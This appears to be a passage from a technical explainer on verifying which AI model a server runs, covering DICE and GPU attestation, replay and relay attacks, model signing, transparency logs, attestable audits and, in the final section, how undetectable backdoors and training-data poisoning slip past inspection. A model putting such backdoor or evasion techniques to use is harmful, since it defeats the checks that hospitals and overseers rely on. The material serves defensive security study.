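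Later stages can continue the chain. In Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, each stage uses the current value in place of U to compute the next, for example K₁ = HMAC(K₀, H(G)) for a second stage G. Changing one stage therefore changes the secrets of that stage and all later ones, even if the later stages themselves are unchanged, as Electronic Design's *TCG Rolls the DICE for Automotive Security* explains. According to Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification*, patching a flaw that exposed a secret automatically gives the device new keys.

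However, legitimate updates also change the keys, and someone has to certify the new ones. A manufacturer can avoid most of this by putting F in read-only memory, so that the device's basic identity rarely changes. Certificates can also carry the measurements, and the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), published in July as a draft for comment, defines certificate extensions for this.

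Nothing measures the DICE code itself, so the manufacturer can update it without changing K₀, and the verifier has to trust the update process. If genuine firmware leaks K₀, whoever obtains it may be able to impersonate the device. The manufacturer may know U, depending on how the factory installs it. Anyone who knows U and the hash of an approved firmware version can compute K₀ and sign as the device without having the device itself.

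NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, also derives its attestation key from firmware measurements and a secret fused into the chip. NVIDIA has published only part of the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs more of it by comparing intercepted communication between NVIDIA's software and the chip with patents and public talks. Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique identity key fused into the silicon. At start-up, unchangeable boot code loads and authenticates the first firmware of the GPU's system processor. The GPU then derives the attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. Further certificates link the identity key to NVIDIA.

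The driver supplies some of this firmware from the server's ordinary memory, where an administrator could alter it, but the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running it. The derived key adds protection mainly when the signature check is not enough, for example when someone installs an old but genuine version with a known flaw. Even then, the new attestation key may have a valid certificate, because the identity key can presumably certify it too, so the verifier still has to examine the measurements. The H100's report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration.

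Outsiders cannot see some of the process. NVIDIA engineers have said in a talk that one of the GPU's security processors handles attestation, but the company's patents describe a different one doing it. Gu and colleagues argue that the discrepancy doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. They are probably right, but the hospital still has to rely on NVIDIA's account of what happens inside that boundary.

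### Firmware outside the chain

A chain that covers only the main processor can miss the chip that runs the model. Arm's Mali GPUs, common in mobile devices, contain a small controller that schedules tasks and manages access to memory. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that the operating system loads this controller's firmware from an ordinary file with no signature check. The designers of several protected environments for these GPUs had assumed that the firmware was genuine. In an attack named MOLE, researchers who controlled the operating system's kernel replaced the firmware, which let them read protected data at more than 40 MB per second and change an AI model's results unnoticed.

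If the hospital's server had an accelerator like this, its loader, kernel and weights could all match their reference values while the GPU returned altered summaries. If the kernel hashed the firmware file, the hash would reveal whether someone had replaced the file before start-up, but it would not help against an attacker who later takes over the kernel and reloads the firmware.

Hasan's proposal, FAARM, therefore moves the check to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The monitor checks the manufacturer's signature and the version number, copies the firmware to the controller's memory and locks that memory against changes. As written, the procedure accepts only a version number higher than the last one accepted, so a device would reject the same firmware the next time it starts. To work, the procedure would also have to accept an equal version number.

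Over 100 runs, hashing the firmware and verifying its signature took 1.34 milliseconds on average. Locking took another 0.22 milliseconds, for a total of 1.56. Hasan compares this with a typical GPU initialisation of more than 100 milliseconds, which puts the overhead below 2 per cent. FAARM also blocked all 50 attempts to load tampered firmware and all 50 attempts to load an old version.

These results come from an emulation in Google Colab, a cloud service for running code, with ordinary files standing in for the protected version counter. They suggest, unsurprisingly, that checking a signature adds little overhead, but they don't give the delay on a Mali chip or show that its memory lock would withstand a real attack. Hasan acknowledges that FAARM still needs testing on physical hardware. The prototype is a form of secure boot, despite the word "attestation" in its full name. Hasan leaves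 remote attestation to future work, so a verifier elsewhere, like the hospital, would have no evidence that the check took place.

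## Nonces, signed reports and how the verifier checks them

A remote verifier gets its evidence in a signed report, which anyone who handles it can copy. Suppose the hospital's protocol had no nonce. In April the server holds the approved weights and returns m with a signature on m. The administrator saves this message, installs backdoored weights in May and answers every later request with the saved copy. The signature is genuine and m equals r, so the hospital accepts the April report for as long as it trusts the key. This attack, called a *replay*, requires neither the signing key nor a flaw in the hash function.

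If the signature also covers a nonce, the saved report works only when the hospital happens to send April's nonce again.

### How long the nonce should be

An attacker can collect many reports. While his server is still clean, an administrator can send it challenges of his own, because the security chip signs whatever nonce it receives. If he stores the answers to q different challenges and the hospital then draws a random nonce of b bits, the chance that one of his recordings fits is

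q / 2ᵇ.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites a measurement of about 550 milliseconds for one signed report from a TPM chip, so an attacker could record a million reports in a little over six days. With a 32-bit nonce, the chance that one of those recordings fits a given challenge is 10⁶ / 2³², or about 0.02 per cent. But the attacker may get many attempts, because he can leave a challenge unanswered when he has no recording for it. If the hospital's program treats the silence as a network fault and tries again every minute with a new nonce, one of his recordings will fit after about three days on average.

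With 256 bits, the chance falls to about 10⁻⁷¹, and retrying doesn't help. NVIDIA's GPUs use nonces of this length, according to Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service checks the GPUs' reports. The formula assumes that the nonce is random. If the attacker can predict it, a longer nonce gives no extra protection.

### When nothing signs the answer

A device without an attestation key can return only a hash, so the nonce n has to be part of the hashed input. It should come before the weights W. If it comes after them, as in H(W ‖ n), a server can save the hash function's intermediate state after processing W, delete W, and still answer new nonces. A 32-byte nonce and the padding fit into one more block, so each answer takes the cheating server a single hashing step, while an honest server that hashes the file each time needs about seven minutes.

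A Merkle tree has the same weakness if the nonce enters only at the top, as in H(n ‖ root), because the server can keep the root and discard everything below it. The nonce has to go into every leaf:

xᵢ = H(0 ‖ n ‖ Bᵢ).

The hospital doesn't have W, so it can't compute the right answer to such a challenge. Someone it trusts who has W could prepare a list of nonces and answers, and the hospital would use each pair once. A year of daily checks needs 365 pairs, which occupy 23 KB and take about 43 hours of sequential hashing to compute. If the list leaks to the server's administrator, he can use it to answer the challenges without having the weights.

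A signature makes all this unnecessary. Nobody can attach a new nonce to an old measurement without the attestation key, so the server can hash W once and sign the result many times. However, a new signature may cover an old measurement.

### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

Checking the nonce lets the verifier confirm that the prover signed the report after the nonce was generated. According to Birkholz and colleagues, the verifier can't tell from the nonce when the prover produced the values in the report. Tschofenig (2026), in *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation*, gives the example of a bootloader's measurement, which normally changes when someone updates the bootloader, not when a verifier sends a new nonce. If the hospital's server hashed its weights at start-up three weeks ago, it may sign that old hash together with today's nonce. Birkholz and colleagues leave it to the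 signer to make sure its values are still fresh.

Instead of a nonce, a prover can include a timestamp or an *epoch identifier* in a report to show that it is recent. An epoch identifier is a value that a central distributor periodically sends to provers and verifiers.

| | Nonce | Timestamp | Epoch identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a reliable clock | At most the verifier, to set a deadline for the reply | Prover and verifier, with their clocks synchronised | Only the distributor |
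| What the verifier has to store | Every nonce awaiting a reply | Nothing for each prover | A few recent identifiers |
| How an attacker might pass off an old report | He guesses the nonce in advance | He changes the prover's clock | He delays the identifiers |

Timestamps let the server send reports without waiting for a request, but they are reliable only if the server's clock is. An administrator who can set the clock forward could have an untampered server sign July's report in April.

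Epoch identifiers suit a verifier with thousands of servers, since it doesn't have to store a separate nonce for each. Because the identifiers arrive at different times, the verifier has to accept a few old ones. If the distributor sends one every ten seconds and some servers receive it 30 seconds late, the verifier should accept the current identifier and the three before it. An attacker who holds back new identifiers from the verifier may get it to accept a report from before the server was compromised. Birkholz and colleagues note that a protected connection can reveal altered, missing or reordered identifiers, but can't prevent an attacker from delaying them.

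The methods can be combined. If the prover's clock is tamper-proof but set to the wrong time, one exchange with a nonce can establish how far off it is, and timestamps suffice from then on. The hospital has only one server to check, so a nonce is the simplest choice.

### One GPU attestation from nonce to verdict

NVIDIA's H100 shows what the bare protocol's five steps become in a commercial product. The GPU works together with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor isolated from the machine's own operator. Here the TEE is a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host system can't read it. Gu and colleagues intercepted the exchange between the two. In the version they describe, the verifier is a program inside the virtual machine:

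1. The verifier draws a 32-byte nonce.
2. It asks for the GPU's certificates. The driver talks to the GPU through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for exchanging certificates, measurements and keys with devices. For its network cards, NVIDIA (2025) lists separate SPDM commands for fetching certificates, sending a challenge and requesting measurements.
3. The verifier assembles a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU for its attestation and identity keys and three from the driver. It replaces the last of these, NVIDIA's root certificate, with its own copy, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false NVIDIA.
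4. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature with the public key from the attestation certificate. It also checks that the report contains the nonce from step 1.
6. It reads the report's 64 measurement records and a separate block that identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.
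7. It downloads two *reference integrity manifests*, one for that driver version and one for that VBIOS version. They are signed lists of acceptable hashes, and the verifier has to trust whoever signed them. It checks their format, signatures and certificates.
8. It compares each measurement with the values that the manifests allow. If one doesn't match, the GPU fails.
9. If everything matches, the verifier reports success, and the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

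NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results a verifier returns, also includes a check that compares the firmware identifier in the certificate with the one in the report. Other results show whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging functions are off. The reply about revoked certificates has its own nonce, so that an attacker can't replay a reply from before the revocation. Revocation matters a great deal here because the device certificates in Intel's sample result don't expire until 31 December 9999.

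According to NVIDIA's list, the architecture check accepts only Ampere and Hopper GPUs, but in Intel's sample, GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation also pass. Anyone writing rules for judging these reports should test those rules on real output as well as read the documentation.

The hospital shouldn't trust a "success" message from a program that the administrator controls, but it can have an outside service check the evidence. Intel's service verifies the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA and returns both results in one token, covering up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel can also run the GPU check itself, but it still needs NVIDIA for the manifests and the revocation status. The hospital must therefore decide in advance whether to stop sending letters during an outage. If it continues without a check, an attacker can avoid attestation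 by blocking the connection.

### The model is missing from the GPU's report

The GPU's report covers its firmware, driver and configuration. A user of NVIDIA's developer forum asked, in *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, whether the report could also identify the process, container or model running on the GPU at a given time. None of the 31 entries NVIDIA lists for each GPU identifies these, so a GPU running a backdoored model can return the same measurements as one running W.

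The CPU's report can fill part of this gap. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), which presents a design for clusters of confidential virtual machines, explains that the report covers the firmware, the kernel and the initial files. The CPU's security processor hashes these before the virtual machine's operating system starts. But the inference program usually arrives later as a *container image*, a package with the program and everything it needs, so this launch measurement doesn't include it.

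Asad and colleagues solve this by putting a rule in the part that the CPU does measure. The rule can be a list of permitted image hashes or a public key that must verify the signature on every image. The hospital could have the weights handled the same way. The measured files would include r and a loading program that refuses any weights with a different hash. A correct launch measurement would then show that the machine started with a program that accepts only W. The hospital would still have to examine that program or trust someone who has.

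Asad and colleagues make the public key their default for platforms with many customers, because a new image then doesn't change the launch measurement. The list is safer for the hospital, because if the supplier held the signing key, it could approve a backdoored model without the hospital noticing any change in the report.

The two reports must also come from a virtual machine and a GPU that are connected to each other. An administrator could present the report of a clean virtual machine with one from a clean GPU in another server, and using the same nonce in both wouldn't reveal the mismatch. The encrypted session between the driver and the GPU links the virtual machine to its GPU. At start-up, the driver and GPU agree on a master secret, from which they derive keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 of them on an H100. If the launch measurement covers the driver and the verifying program,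 the hospital can examine whether that software checks the same GPU it later sends the weights to. The CPU's report thus supports the GPU's, so Intel prefers to check them together and says that a GPU alone isn't a complete TEE. The software should repeat the check whenever the GPU is reset or replaced, because Gu and colleagues' threat model includes a host that detaches GPUs or reassigns them to other virtual machines.

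### A fresh answer from the wrong machine

A nonce shows that an answer is recent, but not which machine gave it. Suppose the administrator puts an altered server in front of a clean one. The hospital connects to the altered server and sends a nonce. In what is called a *relay*, the altered server passes the nonce to the clean one, receives a valid report and returns it to the hospital. The hospital then sends its patients' letters to the altered server.

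The altered server can also forward the letters to the clean one and return genuine summaries, so the hospital sees nothing unusual. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay. It points out that a valid server certificate and a valid attestation report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

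The remedy is to bind the report to the connection. Most internet services encrypt connections with a protocol called TLS. In its current version, the client picks a secret x and sends X = gˣ, and the server picks a secret y and sends Y = gʸ. Both can compute gˣʸ, from which they derive the connection's keys, while an eavesdropper who sees only X and Y can't. The server can include its *key share* Y in the attestation report:

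s = Sign(m ‖ n ‖ H(Y)).

The hospital checks that Y is the share from its own connection. To read the letters, the altered server has to use a share, Y′, whose secret it holds. The clean server's report contains H(Y) for its own share, so the comparison fails. But shares are public, so the altered server could request a report of Y′ from the clean one. The measured software must therefore report only shares that come from inside its own protected environment. Gu, Chen and colleagues designed TLSLatch to establish this. TLSLatch also holds back the client's data until the check succeeds.

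Many older designs bind the report to the server's long-term key instead. Anyone who steals that key can open a new connection with their own share, sign that share with the stolen key and present a valid report, even one with a fresh nonce. Binding the report to the current share prevents this because the stolen key doesn't reveal y.

The binding is hard to get right. A program can attest before, during or after the *handshake*, the opening exchange in which TLS sets up its keys. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, examined attestation during the handshake with ProVerif, a tool that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks, and found relay attacks. In a July draft, Sardar (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.3 and 5.9 for two other attacks on confidential computing,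 and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. Three scores are weak evidence for that ranking, but the flaw is serious for anyone sending secrets over the connection. An August version of the draft, an individual submission to the IETF (2026), finds that a proposed successor is also open to relay because its binding includes no shared secret. Attesting after the handshake may avoid the problem, since both sides then have a secret that an eavesdropper can't copy.

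*PRA-TLS* (2026) looks for relays inside the prover. One protected component receives the verifier's nonce and encrypts it with a key that depends on the machine. A separate program puts the nonce into the evidence, and a second protected component tries to decrypt the encrypted copy. The two components derive the same key only if they run on the same machine, so decryption fails if an attacker has passed the request to another one.

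Binding to the connection still doesn't show whose machine is at the other end. An attacker could run the approved software on a genuine server of his own, where he might get at the data by tampering with the hardware. Sakurai therefore proposes that an organisation sign the unique chip identifier of each of its CPUs. The verifier compares the identifier in the report with the one in the organisation's certificate, which takes about 5 milliseconds. The comparison exposes a report from a stranger's machine, but does nothing when an impostor relays the challenge to the very server that the hospital expects. The hospital needs both kinds of binding:

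| What the hospital checks besides measurement and signature | Old recording | Relay to the right server | Connection to a stranger's approved server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Nonce | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Nonce and chip identifier | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Nonce and key share | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| All three | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

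### What confidential mode costs

A GPU provides this kind of protected service only in confidential mode, which encrypts its traffic with the CPU and with other GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential mode slows down a server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload on the same hardware, once with the mode on and once with it off.

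| Workload on B200 GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard software | About 35 to 39 per cent |
| One GPU, patched software | Usually about 1 per cent, at worst 6.5 |
| Four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5 per cent |
| Eight GPUs, well configured | About 3 per cent |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13 per cent |

The arithmetic is hardly any slower in confidential mode, but each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a model needed about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. The worst losses on a single GPU came instead from standard software that made the GPU wait while the CPU read back each new piece of text. A patch moved the reading into the background.

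With several GPUs, the encrypted traffic between them adds a minimum delay that software can't remove, and the share of time lost depends on the task. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but only a few per cent for answers of 2,048. The hospital's task is summarising letters, which means reading much and writing little, so it would lose a larger share of time. However, the hospital's 128 GiB of weights would fit on one B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory, and a single GPU has no such traffic.

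Loading the model also takes longer. In one test, data reached the GPU at 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6. At that rate, the hospital's weights would take 39 seconds to load instead of about three. Other transfers in the same study ran at roughly 10 GB per second, which would reduce the loading time to 14 seconds. Either delay is tolerable for a model that stays in memory for days.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential-computing systems, so they have an interest in low figures. But they also publish the unfavourable ones, and they say that NVIDIA independently reports low single-digit losses. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable loss of throughput on the previous generation of GPUs, though the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential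 mode.

The B200 figures exclude the time for attestation and the start-up time of the virtual machine. Sakurai's measurements suggest that verifying a CPU report takes about 14 milliseconds, or about 120 milliseconds when a remote service does it, not counting the time to create and send the report.

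## Where the reference values come from

A matching measurement shows that the server holds the same data as the reference, but not whether the reference itself was sound. If r is the hash of a backdoored model, a successful check shows that the server still holds the backdoored model. In the basic protocol, the hospital got r from a source it trusted. In practice, that source may be the hospital's own build of the software, a build that several outsiders have repeated, a supplier's signature or a public log.

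### Building the software again

If the supplier shares the source code of its inference program, the hospital can compile the program itself and use the hash of the result as its reference value. This protects the hospital against an intruder on the supplier's build machine, who could add malicious code to the finished program without changing the source code. The hospital still has to trust the compiler and whoever wrote the source code.

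Two builds of the same source code often have different hashes even without tampering, because compilers may write the date and folder names into a program or process its files in a varying order. A *reproducible build* removes these differences by fixing the date, the order of the files and the version of every tool, so everyone who follows the same steps gets the same bytes. Instead of building the program itself, the hospital can then accept a hash on which, say, a university, a security firm and one of the supplier's competitors agree. To fool the hospital, an attacker would have to corrupt all three builds in exactly the same way. Agreement wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the source code, however, because all three builds would contain it.

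A supplier that wants to keep its source private could run the build inside a trusted execution environment, which signs hashes of the build's inputs and outputs. In their design for confidential clusters, Asad and colleagues mention an attested build system of this kind, Kettle, but leave the details to a separate publication.

None of this helps much with the weights. Their equivalent of source code is the training data and the training program, and repeating the training of a large model costs far more than a hospital can spend. The result would probably have a different hash anyway, because GPUs don't always round sums the same way. With an open-weight model, the hospital can at least hash the copy it tested. Otherwise it needs r from someone else, usually the supplier.

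### A supplier's signature

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file of the model with its hash and has one digital signature covering the whole list. The list can include the weights, the configuration, the datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Because one signature covers everything, an attacker can't combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine tokenizer from another undetected.

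To verify a model, the software checks the signature and extracts the signed list. It then hashes the files on disk to make a second list. According to Sigstore's documentation, any difference between the two lists means the model has lost its integrity.

The hospital also has to know whose key made the signature. OMS accepts certificates from a company's own system, self-signed certificates and bare keys. An impostor can make a self-signed certificate or a bare key in seconds, so the hospital would have to confirm who owns it some other way, perhaps by telephone.

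OMS also works with Sigstore, a signing service that spares developers from looking after a long-lived private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the service as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. Signing goes like this:

1. The training program, or a developer, proves its identity to Sigstore through OpenID Connect, the login standard behind many "sign in with" buttons.
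2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a signing key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the model. The signature and the certificate go into a public log.
4. The supplier uploads the model together with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the signature.

By the time the hospital downloads the model, the certificate has expired. This doesn't matter, because the log entry shows that the signature was made during the short period when the certificate was valid.

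The hospital has to tell the verification program which signer's identity to accept. Anyone can sign a model with Sigstore under their own name, so a program that accepted every valid signature would also accept a backdoored model signed by the attacker.

A thief has no long-lived key to steal, but he could take over an employee's account and sign as the company. The log makes a rogue insider's signature public but doesn't stop him from signing, so someone at the company still has to notice an entry that nobody there ordered. Sigstore slightly overstates the protection when it says that monitoring the log means such an insider cannot release models as if the company had signed them.

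### Append-only logs

A log is useful as evidence only if its operator can't rewrite it without detection. *Transparency logs* therefore arrange their entries as the leaves of a Merkle tree, and the operator signs the root. A few hashes then prove that the log includes a particular entry, just as they prove that a block belongs to the weights.

A second kind of proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the log held four entries yesterday, with the root R₄, and holds six today, with the root R₆. The operator sends the value of the node above the two new entries:

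y = H(1 ‖ x₅ ‖ x₆).

The hospital, which kept R₄, computes H(1 ‖ R₄ ‖ y) and compares the result with R₆. If the operator had altered or removed one of the first four entries, today's tree would have a different value in place of R₄, and the comparison would fail.

The operator could still keep two logs, each consistent, and show one to the hospital and the other to everyone else. The hospital can catch this by comparing its root with the roots other users received.

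An attacker who wants to give one hospital a special version of a model has to enter that version's hash in a public log that the supplier, its competitors and any researcher can read, so the attacker can't make the change secretly. The log doesn't show whether a version is backdoored, because the hash of a backdoored model looks like any other.

### Apple's published measurements

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) applies this principle to AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records the measurements of all PCC software in an append-only log. Before sending a request, a user's device automatically checks the attested measurements of the available servers. It encrypts the request only for servers that match a release in the log, so a server with unlisted software can't decrypt it. Servers also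 can't load extra programs later, because they run only code on a list that Apple has signed in advance.

Outsiders can download the software images and check them against the log. Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of its log entry, or as soon as relevant updates are available, whichever is earlier. A phone may therefore send data to software that nobody outside the company has yet been able to examine. But Apple couldn't hide a backdoor by publishing a cleaned-up image afterwards, because that image's hash wouldn't match the one in the log.

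In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced tools that verify the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who executes code that the attestation doesn't cover. Apple published source code for only certain key components, so researchers can inspect the images but can't rebuild a complete one from source. Finding a deliberate backdoor is much harder in compiled code than in source code.

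An ordinary mistake can also stay in published software for some time. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes an error in how PCC handled file paths that might have let an attacker in a privileged network position obtain sensitive information. Apple fixed it in release 5E290.3. A server running an earlier release could have matched its log entry and still had the flaw.

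The hardware needs a reference too. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple keeps a separate append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, which should help guard against the approved software running on a server outside it. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent manufacturers, so dishonesty or carelessness at one manufacturer isn't enough to make forgery possible. Apple said it would phase in all the protections over a summer preview period.

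When Google first released its comparable service, Private AI Compute, it cited an external auditor's validation of the design and promised more transparency and attestation later. The service already had a transparency log, and NCC Group (2025) reviewed how it matched binaries. Such an audit is valuable, but it covers the system the auditor saw, while Apple's devices repeat their comparison as the software changes.

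Publication can also give users more confidence than it should. In a user study, *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) found that greater transparency made participants more comfortable, and that some misunderstood what transparency meant.

### Updates

Updates make the hospital's reference value r harder to manage. Suppliers fix bugs and usually update their servers in stages, so several versions are valid at the same time. Suppose the weights, inference code, settings, driver and firmware each have three approved versions. A verifier that checks one combined hash would need 3⁵ = 243 reference values to cover every combination, but only 15 if it checks a separate hash for each part. This is also a reason to publish manifests that each cover a single driver or firmware version, as NVIDIA does.

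Some combinations may be unsafe even though every part is approved, for instance if a new inference program relies on a check that only the new driver makes. The hospital's rule must then list the permitted combinations as well as the permitted parts.

An old inference program's signature and log entry remain valid even after someone finds a serious flaw in the program. An administrator can then reinstall it and exploit the flaw, which is called a *rollback* attack. The usual defence, as in FAARM, is to include a version number in the signed data. The verifier stores the lowest number it still accepts and raises that minimum after each security fix. If a new version is faulty, the supplier can return to the old code by releasing it again under a higher number.

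A minimum version number works only when every flawed version is older than every acceptable one. To withdraw a single version, the supplier has to *revoke* it by publishing a statement that its hash is no longer acceptable, because entries in an append-only log can't be deleted. The verifier has to receive that statement, and an attacker who controls the network could hold it back. The supplier can therefore sign a complete list of revoked hashes every day, with an expiry date, and the hospital can refuse to rely on a list that has expired. Sigstore's short-lived certificates don't solve this problem, because signatures made with them are meant to stay valid after the certificates expire.

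Publishing reference hashes late causes false alarms. If a supplier changes some part of the stack 50 times a year and publishes each new hash two days late, a daily check would raise about 100 false alarms a year. If real tampering set off one alarm in ten years, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. A two-day grace period for unknown hashes would prevent these false alarms, but it would also let tampering go unreported for two days.

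The better remedy is to publish the hash before installing the software. Apple's design practically forces the company to do this, since devices won't send requests to a server whose software isn't yet in the log. The hospital could achieve the same effect by having its own server withhold patients' letters until the new hash is on the approved list. It could allow routine driver updates as soon as the supplier publishes them, but require new tests before accepting different weights.

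### Tying a test result to the deployed model

If an evaluator publishes a safety report on a model, the hospital will want to know whether the same model summarises its letters. The simple solution is for the evaluator to include the hashes of the weights, system prompt and other settings used in the test alongside the result. The hospital can then use these hashes as reference values.

This requires the evaluator to have the weights, or to trust the supplier's statement of their hash. Suppliers seldom share their weights, and evaluators may want to hide their test questions from suppliers, who could train the model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, bring the two together inside a TEE, where neither side can see the other's data:

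1. The TEE starts from a published software image and generates a key pair. Its attestation report covers the image and the public key.
2. The supplier and the evaluator each check this report. The supplier encrypts its model M for the TEE, and the evaluator does the same with its test program AC and test data AD.
3. The TEE decrypts and hashes all of them, runs the test in an isolated area and computes an overall result, R.
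4. It signs a statement that links H(M), H(AC) and H(AD) to R, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
5. Later, another TEE loads the model for users. It fetches the statement from the log, hashes the model it has received and stops if the two hashes differ.

With each answer, the user can get a signed record of the model, the question, the answer and the test result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident to prove that the model in control had passed its audit. They publish the test environment's build scripts as well as its image, so outsiders can rebuild it. Apple does not offer this for the whole of PCC.

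The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, using 500 questions for each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without protection. The reported cost is 21.7 times that of the GPU, but the paper's price table suggests that this figure is for a processor without a TEE. The protected version costs $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12.

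These measurements are a poor guide to the overhead of an audit today, because confidential GPUs have become much more capable. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs to bring the overhead down to about five times, and they considered it a limitation that confidential computing didn't work across several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs show that this limitation no longer applies.

The test result varies, a weakness that faster hardware won't remove. The prototype's model chose its words partly at random, and on three similar set-ups it answered 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 per cent of a set of knowledge questions correctly. A supplier could repeat the audit and show customers only the best statement, and all the signatures would still be valid. The hospital should therefore ask how many times the supplier ran the audit, and an evaluator could require a log entry for every run started.

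Another weakness is that the audit may test a compressed model instead of the one deployed. Because memory was limited, the prototype used a version of the model quantised to 4 bits. Schnabl and colleagues had a TEE quantise the model and sign the hashes of both versions, which proves that the small model came from the large one. They argue that a supplier could then deploy the large model and offer the audit of the small one as a valid approximation, but their results make this doubtful. The uncompressed model answered 58.9 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 51.4 per cent for the compressed one, and its summaries scored 0.58 instead of 0.47 for similarity to the reference text. The two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in, which may explain part of the gap, but a hospital that uses a model for summaries should still want a test of the version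 it runs.

The parties also have to trust the TEE's manufacturer. They could run the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers and let each reader choose which manufacturer to trust. But the supplier would then have to load its secret weights into every TEE, and a single compromised one could leak the weights.

### A backdoor older than the reference

None of these methods helps against an insider who poisoned the training data or planted a backdoor before anyone recorded the reference. The supplier signs the backdoored model in good faith, and the log permanently stores its hash.

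Examining the model before recording r, however thoroughly, is not enough in general to avoid this, as Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider a client who hires a dishonest contractor to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and they give two constructions.

The first backdoor works with any classifier. The contractor adds a hidden part that checks for a digital signature in the fine details of the input, such as tiny changes in an image's pixel values. If the signature is valid, the model gives the contractor's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one, so the result holds as long as secure digital signatures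 exist. Someone who could read the weights might still find the signature check.

The second construction withstands even a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much simpler kind of model. The model computes many features of the input x, each of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where g is a list of random numbers and b a random shift, and then adds the features up with weights that it has learned. The contractor chooses a secret direction ω and draws each g so that g · ω is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding ω to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, all the features change sign, and a "yes" becomes a "no". Without knowing ω, nobody can efficiently distinguish these lists from honest random ones, provided that a problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe.

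The hospital's language model has many layers and learned its features in training, so the second proof doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't show that backdoors in practice are this well made. But it rules out a universal test, so inspecting the finished weights can't give suppliers a general way to certify that a model is clean. An attestable audit of a backdoored model would correctly report an excellent score but miss the backdoor.

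The best reply is to record how the model was made. In the second construction, the contractor follows the training procedure and uses honest data, and cheats only in drawing the random numbers. This trick would fail if the random numbers had to come from a public source he couldn't influence and someone could repeat the calculation. A full record would contain hashes of the training data, the training program, its settings, the starting weights and the random seed.

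Hashes of the data would also stop some kinds of poisoning. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses. Gan and Ghodsi cite research showing that an attacker can buy an expired domain from such a list and put different images there. If the list includes a hash for each image, the developer's download program can discard the substitutes. But it will keep any image that was already poisoned when the hash was computed, so the hospital's original problem also applies to the training data.

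A record also doesn't prove that the supplier trained the model as described. To prove that, someone would have to repeat the training, which is expensive and rarely gives identical weights, or the supplier would have to run it in a TEE that signs the hashes of its inputs and result. Schnabl and colleagues think their preparation step could be extended to fine-tuning, which is much smaller than the original training. Even a perfect record of a training set with billions of documents doesn't show whether anyone has read them.

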